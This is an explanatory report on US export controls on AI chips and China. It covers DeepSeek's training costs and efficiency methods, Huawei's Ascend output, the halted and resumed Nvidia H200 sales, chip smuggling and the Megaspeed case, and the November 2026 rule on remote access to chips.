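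DeepSeek saved memory in two main ways. It did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halves the space they take up and doubles the chip's speed. Its engineers say they were the first to show that this works for a very large model. They also compressed the data that a model stores about earlier tokens. A conventional design with V3's dimensions would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, while V3 stores 576.

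These savings let DeepSeek avoid tensor parallelism, a method that splits single calculations across several chips and depends heavily on fast links within a server. Nvidia had slowed those links in the H800. But the workaround left about 15% fewer processing units for the model's own calculations, because DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 on each chip to manage communication.

Only part of this engineering was a response to export controls. The links between DeepSeek's servers were much the same as those in American data centres, and developers everywhere try to keep their chips from sitting idle. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that Google used mixture of experts for translation in 2020 and that DeepSeek published its own version in January 2024. It concludes that V3's architecture was not a sudden breakthrough.

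R1 cost much less than V3 because DeepSeek started from the finished V3 and used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason. The model attempted problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, a program checked the answers, and training made successful approaches more likely. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this took about 198 hours on 512 H800s for an experimental version, R1-Zero, and about 80 hours for R1. Including the preparation of training examples, DeepSeek put the total at 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000.

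### What the stated costs leave out

The V3 figure covers one successful training run. DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs of designs, methods and data. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. If an H800 cost $30,000, the training cluster would have cost about $60 million. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and H20s. DeepSeek has not confirmed this. If the estimate is right, training V3 used about 4% of those chips.

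DeepSeek used its models to help build one another, and the reported cost of each model leaves out the others. V3 learned to reason partly from the outputs of an early model in the R1 series. V3's 5,000 GPU hours of post-training cannot include that model's training, since R1-Zero alone took about 100,000. R1 started from V3, which also rewrote and graded some of R1's training examples. An older model, V2.5, helped write the tests for thousands of programming problems. A newcomer with no earlier models could not have repeated the work for $6 million.

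The published figures could still be accurate. Epoch AI's separate estimate for a later version of R1 is consistent with a training run of the size DeepSeek describes. The figures measure how much computing a final training run needs, which matters for export controls because two thousand chips are few enough to smuggle or to buy through a front company.

### Did the controls fail?

Critics point to what DeepSeek achieved while the controls were in force. By DeepSeek's own tests, its December 2024 model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had both come out six or seven months earlier. DeepSeek's R1 model followed within weeks.

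Defenders of the controls reply that DeepSeek used chips it could buy legally. The controls did not cover the H800 for most of 2023, and the A100s DeepSeek used for its early reasoning experiments had been on sale in China before October 2022. Neither paper gives purchase dates, and outsiders cannot check which chips DeepSeek used, but both papers are consistent with this account. The H800 computes as fast as the H100 but has slower links between chips, so V3 is good evidence that slower links alone will not stop a capable developer. It is much weaker evidence about a rule that reduces computing speed.

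The H20 gives a rough idea of what such a rule can do. The H800's TPP is about 6.7 times the H20's, so V3's 54 days of pretraining would have taken about a year on 2,048 H20s, all else being equal. DeepSeek could instead have finished in 54 days with about 13,700 H20s, which a large Chinese company could have bought legally in 2024. The 2023 rule therefore made a run like V3's slower or more expensive, but not impossible.

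Defenders also argue that controls act with a delay. A chip bought in 2023 still works in 2026, so a ban hurts Chinese companies later, when American developers fill new data centres with chips that China cannot buy. One such chip is Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100 generation, which has a TPP of about 36,000. On this view, R1 came too early to test the controls, and their effect should appear in 2025 and 2026.

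The best-known evidence cited by defenders of the controls comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He said this five months before V3 came out, so he was not making excuses for a disappointing model. But a company whose founder feels short of chips may still stay close behind the leaders.

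### What DeepSeek did next

DeepSeek's next generation of models came slowly, as we would expect if a shortage of chips was holding the company back. It released a preview of V4 in April 2026, sixteen months after V3, whereas V3 had come only seven months after V2. Until then, it kept releasing models with the V3 architecture. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) lists six released by the end of May 2025: V3 itself, R1, R1-Zero, an update each of V3 and R1, and a model for mathematical proofs. More updates of V3 followed in August and December.

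The updates needed much less computing than a new model would have. DeepSeek could improve V3 repeatedly through post-training, and all of R1's training took about 5% as many GPU hours as V3's. This approach would make sense for a company short of chips, but also for one with plenty of chips that had just found a way to improve its models with little computing. DeepSeek's partial move to Huawei's chips may also have slowed V4.

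DeepSeek's own remarks are more direct evidence of a shortage. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, the company acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing, and said it planned to use more for pretraining. The admission is fairly credible because DeepSeek had an interest in making V3.2 look good. It does not show that export controls caused the shortage, because American companies also had far more money to spend on chips.

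The size of the lag fits the delay argument less well. Suppose American developers double their computing power every year while DeepSeek's stays the same, and training methods become three times as efficient each year. Under the formula given earlier for a chip shortage, the lag should grow by about seven and a half months (log 2 ÷ log 3 years) every year. It should therefore have grown by more than nine months between R1 in January 2025 and V4 in April 2026.

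The change appears smaller in the published figures. Raschka put R1 a little over four months behind, and CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind, an increase of less than four months. The comparison is rough because they used different tests.

Other Chinese developers worked under the same rules and did not fall steadily further behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026, according to The Korea Times, though it had slipped to ninth by September as American companies released new models. Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, was only 64 days behind. If the controls have a growing effect, something else has offset much of it.

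Several explanations are possible. Chinese companies kept buying H20s, rented chips abroad, obtained some illegally and turned to Huawei, so their supply kept changing, although the example assumes it was fixed. They could also learn from American models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told The Korea Times that Washington had put a lot of energy into controlling inputs such as chips and was only now discovering that the outputs of American models might also transfer technology.

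Some critics make the stronger claim that the controls helped China by forcing its engineers to become efficient. DeepSeek's methods for coping with slow links between chips are some evidence for this. But DeepSeek published those methods, so American developers can use them too, and a company with more chips gains more computing power from the same percentage saving. Much of V3's efficiency also comes from ideas older than the H800.

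### Serving users and running experiments

A chip shortage hinders a single training run less than any other task. DeepSeek could set aside 2,048 chips for two months to train V3 and then use them for something else. Serving users, however, requires chips for as long as the service runs.

DeepSeek reported that over 24 hours in late February 2025, its service for V3 and R1 used an average of about 1,800 H800 chips, with a peak of more than 2,200. At the peak, the service was using more chips than DeepSeek had used to train V3. At that day's average, it would use as many GPU hours in 64 days as the whole training of V3 took, and almost six times as many in a year.

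Reasoning models make the problem worse because they write out long chains of working before they answer. The examples DeepSeek used to teach R1 averaged about 6,100 tokens in mathematics and 1,400 for general questions, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. Every token takes roughly the same amount of arithmetic, so a difficult question can take several times as much computation as an easy one. That may be partly why DeepSeek had to limit access to R1 in early 2025. A shortage of chips in China mainly limits R1's use there. It does little to keep the model from foreigners with their own machines, because R1's weights are public.

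Experiments are harder to observe, because companies rarely say how many they run. Developers usually try an idea on a small model first and repeat it at a larger scale only if it works. DeepSeek tested its reasoning method on a smaller model, using older A100 chips, before moving to V3. A hundred trials that each use 1% of the final run's computing together use as much as the final run, and many of them will fail.

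With fewer chips, a company has to test fewer ideas at once or test them on smaller models, where the results are less reliable. It may still build a good model from methods that others have already tried, because it doesn't have to repeat their failures. The shortage hurts it most when it tries to discover new methods before others do, which may be why DeepSeek still complained about chips after training V3 for under $6 million.

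## Huawei's chips and the interrupted sales of Nvidia's

A Chinese company that cannot buy American chips can turn to Huawei, whose Ascend processors are China's main alternative to Nvidia's. Critics of the chip controls say they hasten this switch, and that the United States will lose sales first and influence over Chinese developers later. If the critics are right, Chinese firms should buy fewer domestic chips whenever American ones are available, and a ban should lead China to make more chips than it otherwise would. The US government stopped and reopened sales more than once between April 2025 and December 2026, which provides a partial test of both predictions.

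### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration halted exports of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits. Three months later it assured Nvidia that shipments could resume (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to China, and its competitor AMD could sell the similar MI325X, in return for a 25% fee to the US government.

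The H200 was a much larger concession. It has more memory than the H100 and computes as fast, with a TPP of about 15,800, more than six times that of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to JD Supra (2026), the change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000. That includes the H200 but not the newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000.

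Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions attached to the licences. Exports could not reduce the supply for American customers or exceed half the quantity sold to them. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) adds that officials would still, by default, refuse permission to re-export the chips or transfer them within China.

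Nvidia's top lawyer told members of Congress in December 2026 that the Commerce Department had shown Nvidia its proposed terms, and that Nvidia had then asked two Chinese buyers, Alibaba and ByteDance, for their views. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) says it is unclear whether the department adopted any of their changes. It also cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s in October despite being on an American blacklist.

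Washington approved far more chips than China received. By the end of May 2026, it had licensed 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to ship, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). At that point, about ten Chinese firms had permission to buy Nvidia's H200, but Nvidia had delivered none. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first known deliveries in August.

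### Why the chips did not arrive

China's government was the main obstacle. In January its officials told some technology companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). Later that month officials let the largest companies prepare orders, but by May the companies had pulled back after new guidance from Beijing. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* mentions a fear that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities, because they had to pass through the United States for the US government to collect its 25%.

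Resentment may also have played a part. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep the country dependent on American technology. Senior Chinese officials took this as an insult, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Regulators privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia, and Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned large AI users that anyone who refused domestic chips was a traitor.

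Beijing relented in August and began approving imports of H200 chips case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States was thought to allow each company as many as 100,000, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 each. A Reuters report carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* says that another 600,000 were in Hong Kong in November, awaiting Beijing's approval to enter the mainland.

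That last number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would have cost $18 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of those sales or the figure for Hong Kong is too high.

On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped these shipments and planned no more. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive while Jensen Huang was briefly out of office, gave no reason. The January rule was still in force at the start of December, so Nvidia could apply for licences to sell the H20 and H200, but not its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Congress was considering several bills to tighten the controls, including the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify where their chips are. Business Standard's *How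 China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that Congress might attach the act to the annual defence bill.

### What it takes to make an AI chip

Huawei can replace Nvidia only if it can complete every stage of making a chip and then persuade developers to write software for that chip. American export controls make some of these stages much harder than others.

Engineers first design the chip, laying out billions of transistors and the connections between them. Huawei has experienced chip designers, who can work despite controls on manufacturing equipment. But those controls affect what they can design, because a design has to suit the factory that will make it.

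A manufacturer then prints the design onto a silicon wafer in many layers, using light to mark out each layer's pattern. The leading factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML makes the EUV machines, and it cannot sell them to China. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, uses older machines whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. It prints the finest layers in several passes, each of which adds time and another chance of error.

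The errors matter most for large chips such as AI processors. If defects fall at random, the share of chips without any is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. For a chip of 6 square centimetres, a factory with 0.1 defects per square centimetre gets 55% good chips and one with 0.3 gets only 17%. These are illustrative numbers, and manufacturers can rescue some faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that SMIC does get substantially fewer good chips from each wafer than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's.

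The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside it so that it can fetch a model's weights quickly. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. In December 2024, the United States restricted exports to China of HBM and more of the equipment for making it. Huawei has since developed its own HBM. The version planned for its Ascend 950DT chip holds 144 gigabytes and transfers 4 terabytes of data a second. Nvidia's Rubin chip has twice as much memory and transfers data about five times as fast.

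The last obstacle is software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's set of programming tools, which engineers have spent nearly two decades improving. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is newer, and developers who move a model to it have to rewrite and test the parts that Nvidia's tools handled. Equipment controls don't prevent this work, and a ban on Nvidia's chips gives Chinese developers a reason to do it. The substitution argument is therefore strongest for software and weakest for manufacturing, where Huawei lacks the machines it needs.

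### How much Huawei can make

Public estimates of Huawei's output come mostly from unnamed people who know its plans. The Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, with half of them from the new Ascend 950 series. Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors, up from $7.5 billion, based on orders it had already received. The two forecasts imply an average price of $8,000 a chip, which is low for this market, so the count may include many less powerful chips.

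The table compares Huawei's planned 950DT with Nvidia's chips by TPP because manufacturers rate chips at different bit lengths. Tom's Hardware gives the 950DT's speed as 1,000 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, and multiplying 1,000 by 8 gives a TPP of 8,000. Nvidia's Rubin reaches 35,000 trillion operations a second in training at 4 bits, for a TPP of 140,000.

| Chip | TPP | Computing speed relative to the 950DT | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | US policy on sales to China, December 2026 |
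|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | 0.3 | 4 | case-by-case licence |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 8,000 | 1 | 4 | not applicable |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 2 | 4.8 | case-by-case licence |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 4.5 | 8 | barred |
| Nvidia Rubin R200 | about 140,000 | 17.5 | 19 to 22 | barred |

The Journal put Nvidia's best chip at about four times the power of Huawei's best, a ratio that fits the B200's generation. The gap with Rubin, which began shipping in the summer of 2026, is several times wider. All these numbers are manufacturers' ratings, and real programs reach only part of the rated performance. Huawei comes much closer to Nvidia on memory speed, which matters most for running models, than on computing speed, which matters most for training them.

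Huawei can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. China has the electricity for this, since it generates about twice as much as the United States. But Qian argues that cheap power helps only if a country has enough chips to use it, and that a shortage of advanced chips and memory holds China back.

By the same measure, Huawei's output for 2026 would equal about 760,000 H200s if all 1.5 million of its chips matched the 950DT. If half were instead the older 910C, which joins two processors in one package and is roughly one and a half times as fast as the 950DT, the total would be nearly a million. Washington had licensed 879,000 H200s and MI325Xs by May. If they had all arrived, they would have given China roughly as much computing power as a year of Huawei's production.

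聯合新聞網 cites an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that China's AI compute in 2025 was 14% of America's, and a forecast that China would still be far behind in 2030. It does not explain the method. Such estimates depend heavily on whether the analyst counts the chips that Chinese firms smuggle in or rent abroad.

Forecasts for later years depend on new factories. According to the Journal, Chinese manufacturers plan to raise their output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. If they succeed, the shortage of domestic chips will largely disappear, but they would have to expand output more than fifteenfold in five years without the best machines. Analysts told the Journal that China would need at least ten years to match today's EUV technology. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, is more hopeful. He told investors that Chinese AI chips were only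 two years behind American ones and that the one serious problem, manufacturing capacity, should ease considerably within five years.

### DeepSeek and Zhipu on Ascend

At least one leading developer, DeepSeek, now routinely runs its finished models on Huawei's chips. Huawei's engineers worked with DeepSeek before it released V4 in April 2026, and Huawei's Ascend servers could run the model the day it came out. DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to V4 but did not offer it to Nvidia or AMD. Orders for the Ascend 950PR, the first version of the 950 that Huawei sold, then grew so fast that its price reportedly rose about 20%. The 950PR was the only Chinese AI processor that could calculate with 8-bit numbers, the format DeepSeek had used to save memory and time on V3.

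Training a model is much more demanding than running it for customers. A company can divide customers' requests among many servers, and if one fails, only the requests on that server are lost. In training, thousands of chips update the same model together for weeks. One faulty chip or slow link can hold up all the others, and a small numerical error can spread through the whole run.

DeepSeek had this difficulty in 2025. The Financial Times' *DeepSeek's next AI model delayed by attempt to use Chinese chips* (2025) reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Ascend chips. Huawei sent a team of engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. The account relies on anonymous sources, though it is consistent with the long wait for V4.

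Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models (also known as Z.ai), has had more success on a smaller scale. In January 2026 it announced that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend chips. This shows that Huawei's hardware and software can complete a training run, but the model is far smaller than a leading language model, so it doesn't show that they can complete one at the frontier. In November Zhipu reportedly postponed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips in other Asian countries, a loss that would have mattered much less if Ascend had been a ready substitute.

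Other evidence suggests that leading Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia chips for training. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. These patterns suggest that developers trained the models on banned Blackwell chips. But DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's CANN, and each model it adapts should make the next one easier to adapt.

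### What controls cost American suppliers

The second half of the substitution argument is that lost sales weaken the American companies whose lead the controls are supposed to protect. Economists have studied this more closely than the effect on AI. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han, Marco Macchiavelli and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls with firms that had no such customers.

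The affected suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including customers that the controls did not cover. The researchers found no sign that the suppliers replaced these customers with partners at home or in allied countries. The suppliers' shares fell relative to the market, losing about $130 billion in value, and their profits, bank borrowing and employment also declined.

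This is good evidence that controls are expensive for the average supplier. It is weak evidence about AI models, because the study covers many industries and mostly concerns restrictions on named Chinese companies, which work differently from a ban on a class of chips. Nvidia is also very different from the average supplier. It earned $107.6 billion from data-centre products in the quarter to October 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and the licensed sales to China made up about 2% of that. Losing sales in China has not left Nvidia short of money for research, because demand elsewhere is so strong.

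It is hard to tell from Chinese patents and research budgets whether export controls encourage innovation, because Beijing subsidises many of the firms that Washington restricts. If a restricted firm files more patents than an unrestricted one, the subsidy may be the reason. A patent also doesn't show that SMIC can make the invention in large numbers.

### Selling against withholding

Supporters of selling American chips to China are concerned with who will control the technology in ten years. They argue that Chinese developers who can buy good American chips will keep writing for CUDA, and that Huawei will lose orders that would have paid for new factories. American officials could also threaten to stop sales in a crisis. Kessler defended the January rule by saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security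 (2026). Supporters hoped that sales would prevent developments like the Ascend version of V4.

This plan needs China's cooperation, but in 2026 Beijing kept out most of the H200s that Washington offered, and Huawei's orders grew anyway. The first prediction of the substitution argument therefore failed, at least in the short run. In December 2025, days after Trump announced the sales, David Sacks, then his adviser on AI, had already said that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Supporters of sales can fairly reply that the offer came too late, and that China might have responded differently in 2022. By the time of the offer, China had lived with the controls for three years, and the sudden halt of the H20 in April 2025 had recently reminded it of the risk of depending on American chips.

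The shortage of manufacturing capacity counts against the second prediction, that a ban makes China produce more chips. Huawei could not meet existing demand in 2026, so extra orders could have raised its prices that year but not its output. H200 sales would therefore have taken little business from Huawei and added almost all of the chips' computing power to China's total. A ban could increase Chinese production more over several years, because reliable demand makes it safer to build factories. But Beijing can guarantee that demand by restricting imports, as it did, whatever Washington decides.

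Supporters of withholding chips care most about the next few years. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in January that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia's chips "were sold freely", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026). The numbers support a more modest version of his claim, since the licensed chips alone could have matched a year of Huawei's output, and the 3.4 million that companies applied for would have exceeded three years' output. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that more than 30% of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military.

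In April, after a classified briefing, Mast and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said in *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026) that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment had strengthened America's advantage. Outsiders cannot check what they heard, and the statement does not separate the effects of the two controls. The equipment controls limit Huawei's output directly, while a ban on chip sales limits how much China can import to make up the shortfall.

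That also means withholding chips will lose much of its value if the equipment controls fail. If Chinese factories come close to their target for 2030, Nvidia will lose a market by refusing to sell, while China will be denied little. But withholding American chips will still make a meaningful difference to China's total supply if poor yields and scarce memory hold those factories back. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how soon China can build good chipmaking machines, and estimates range from ten years to fifty.

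## Smuggled and rented chips: Megaspeed and the rule of November 2026

Chinese developers have two ways to use advanced Nvidia chips that the United States bars them from buying. A smuggler can order the chips for a data centre in another country and secretly send them on to China, which breaks American law. A Chinese company can also rent chips that stay abroad and use them over the internet, which American officials mostly treated as legal until November 2026.

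Inspectors can visit the building that houses a rented chip, and Washington can press the chip's owner to turn a customer away. Once a smuggled chip is running in China, American officials have no practical way to recover it or learn what it is doing. But renting is much easier on a large scale, because a Chinese company can rent thousands of the latest chips, already linked together, and leave power and repairs to someone else, while a smuggler has to conceal every shipment.

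### How many chips smugglers have moved

Customs statistics do not record smuggled chips, so outsiders must estimate their number from indirect evidence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, worth about $4.2 billion at an assumed $30,000 a chip. The range is too wide to support firm conclusions, since 10,000 chips would make about five clusters like the one that trained DeepSeek-V3, while several hundred thousand would be a large fraction of what Huawei planned to produce in 2026.

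Criminal cases give a firmer minimum. In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments said prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling "billions of dollars' worth" of chips, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Even $2 billion would buy about 67,000 chips at $30,000 each. Spread over three years, that is more than 20,000 a year, twice the bottom of the CNAS range, and prosecutors presumably do not catch everyone. But these are charges, not convictions, and some of the money may have paid for whole servers or shipments that never arrived.

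Evidence from a model cannot show whether its developer used smuggled or rented chips. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. If he is right, the chips could have been in Shenzhen illegally or in Malaysia under a rental contract that nobody prosecuted at the time.

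### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how hard it is to tell smuggled chips from rented ones, even after an inspection. According to Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, and committed to buying about $2 billion of Nvidia chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that later reports put its deals with Nvidia at $12 billion. The two figures may cover different periods.

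The company put its chips in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. In September 2024 an official from the Bureau of Industry and Security visited the Malaysian site because the purchases seemed too large. *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic account of a New York Times investigation, reports that some Nvidia equipment was still in its boxes, which worried the Americans because someone could easily have shipped it elsewhere once the inspector left. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence.

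The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Commerce agents and the Singaporean authorities jointly inspected Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its own "no-sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. By late November 2026 neither department had announced charges against Megaspeed.

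Under the rule of October 2023, a company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it operates. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) repeated this in guidance in May. If Megaspeed still had a Chinese parent when it bought the chips, it may have broken the rules even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. American investigators have looked into who owns Megaspeed.

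Megaspeed says it runs a lawful business and complies with American export controls. It also denies renting computing power to Chinese companies, according to ServerNews' *Bridge Data Centres выгнала из своих ЦОД сингапурское ИИ-неооблако Megaspeed*, a Russian summary of reporting by Bloomberg and others. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) states that the company does serve Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of smuggling.

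Private companies cut their ties with Megaspeed well before Washington blacklisted it. In February 2026 Bridge Data Centres, which operated Megaspeed's main Malaysian site, told lenders that it was giving all 68.4 megawatts of Megaspeed's capacity to Zenlayer, a Los Angeles cloud provider. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed and six related firms to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, until 23 November. Suppliers now need a licence to sell them American technology, and officials will probably refuse to grant one.

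The department has not explained why it waited 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Democratic lawmakers are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the inquiry. But the department had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025, and it had held off listing DeepSeek and the Chinese memory maker CXMT, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). This suggests a general freeze on new listings, though other factors may have contributed to the delay.

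The listing may matter most to Megaspeed's landlords and other suppliers, because Nvidia had already stopped supplying the company. Malaysia's trade ministry had its investment agency tell data-centre operators not to host or serve any of the seven firms, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

### How renting stayed legal

The October 2023 rule required a licence to send advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. Most companies took "for an entity" to refer to whoever would own or receive the chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau had also told cloud providers that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. A Malaysian company could therefore buy thousands of H100s and rent them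 to a Chinese one.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rents chips in this way. Aivres, a supplier registered in the United States, helps to buy Nvidia servers and exports them to Aolani, a data-centre operator that rents the computing power to ByteDance. ServerNews' *По бумагам всё чисто*, citing the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, also says that ByteDance's planned data-centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia, will reach 960 megawatts by 2027. The chips in such arrangements, which include Nvidia's B200, can be much better than those China may import.

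### What the November rule requires

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau released an interim final rule called *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. An interim final rule takes effect before the public has commented on it. This one took effect on 19 November, and the Bureau will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

Its main provision concerns data centres outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to one if it knows that the data centre "is providing or will provide access to more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or any of the 22 countries, including China, under an American arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the total processing performance of all the chips concerned. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the number of H100s that reaches the limit is

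12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 334 B200s or 223 of the newer B300s would also exceed the limit.

DeepSeek's training runs show what a Chinese company could still do below the threshold. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, to pretrain V3 in 54 days. With 757 H800s, this would take about 146 days. The 512 chips that DeepSeek used to teach R1 to reason would fall under the limit. The threshold therefore allows experiments and post-training, but a company that wants to pretrain a much larger model than V3 would need a licence or a much longer training run.

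A company can't evade the limit just by dividing a training run between two buildings, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network. Several unconnected sites, each below the limit, would be of little use for training a large model, but they could run finished models for users. The rule is likely to restrict Chinese training more than it restricts the running of finished models abroad.

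The Bureau also reinterpreted its 2023 rule and now says that the phrase "for an entity" has always covered chips for a data centre whose "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute) remote end user" is Chinese. This reading has no minimum size, so a small data centre that rents most of its capacity to one Chinese company could be in breach with far fewer than 758 H100s. The Bureau advises companies that have broken the rule to report themselves.

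#### Who has to check

Chip suppliers must now obtain records from the data centres they sell to, showing who each data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If a data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the Bureau presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the duty also covers customers from other countries that train models for a Chinese company.

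Data-centre operators are responsible too, including for chips they already have. An operator that begins renting out more than the permitted amount to Chinese customers needs a licence even though the chips have not moved, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Operators that were already renting out more than that have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

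A separate provision addresses the risk of smuggling by requiring suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any purpose. The Bureau thinks those countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers send the Bureau monthly reports. Holland & Knight write that chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless every company involved is preapproved. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

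#### Exemptions and weak points

Chinese companies may rent as many chips as they like for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement. The exemption excludes systems that generate new content. But the same chips can run both kinds of system, so an official would have to look at what the chips were running to know whether a company such as ByteDance was complying.

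The rule does not cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. It does not ban the rentals it covers, and the Bureau will review applications case by case. UDN's *失去免死金牌*, a Taiwanese report, says analysts expect the Bureau to refuse chips to data centres where Chinese companies would train language models. It also says that Vietnam, which is not on the list of five, was already attracting data-centre projects. The 12-million limit applies there too, but ordinary shipments do not need the extra licence, so smugglers may find Vietnam a convenient alternative.

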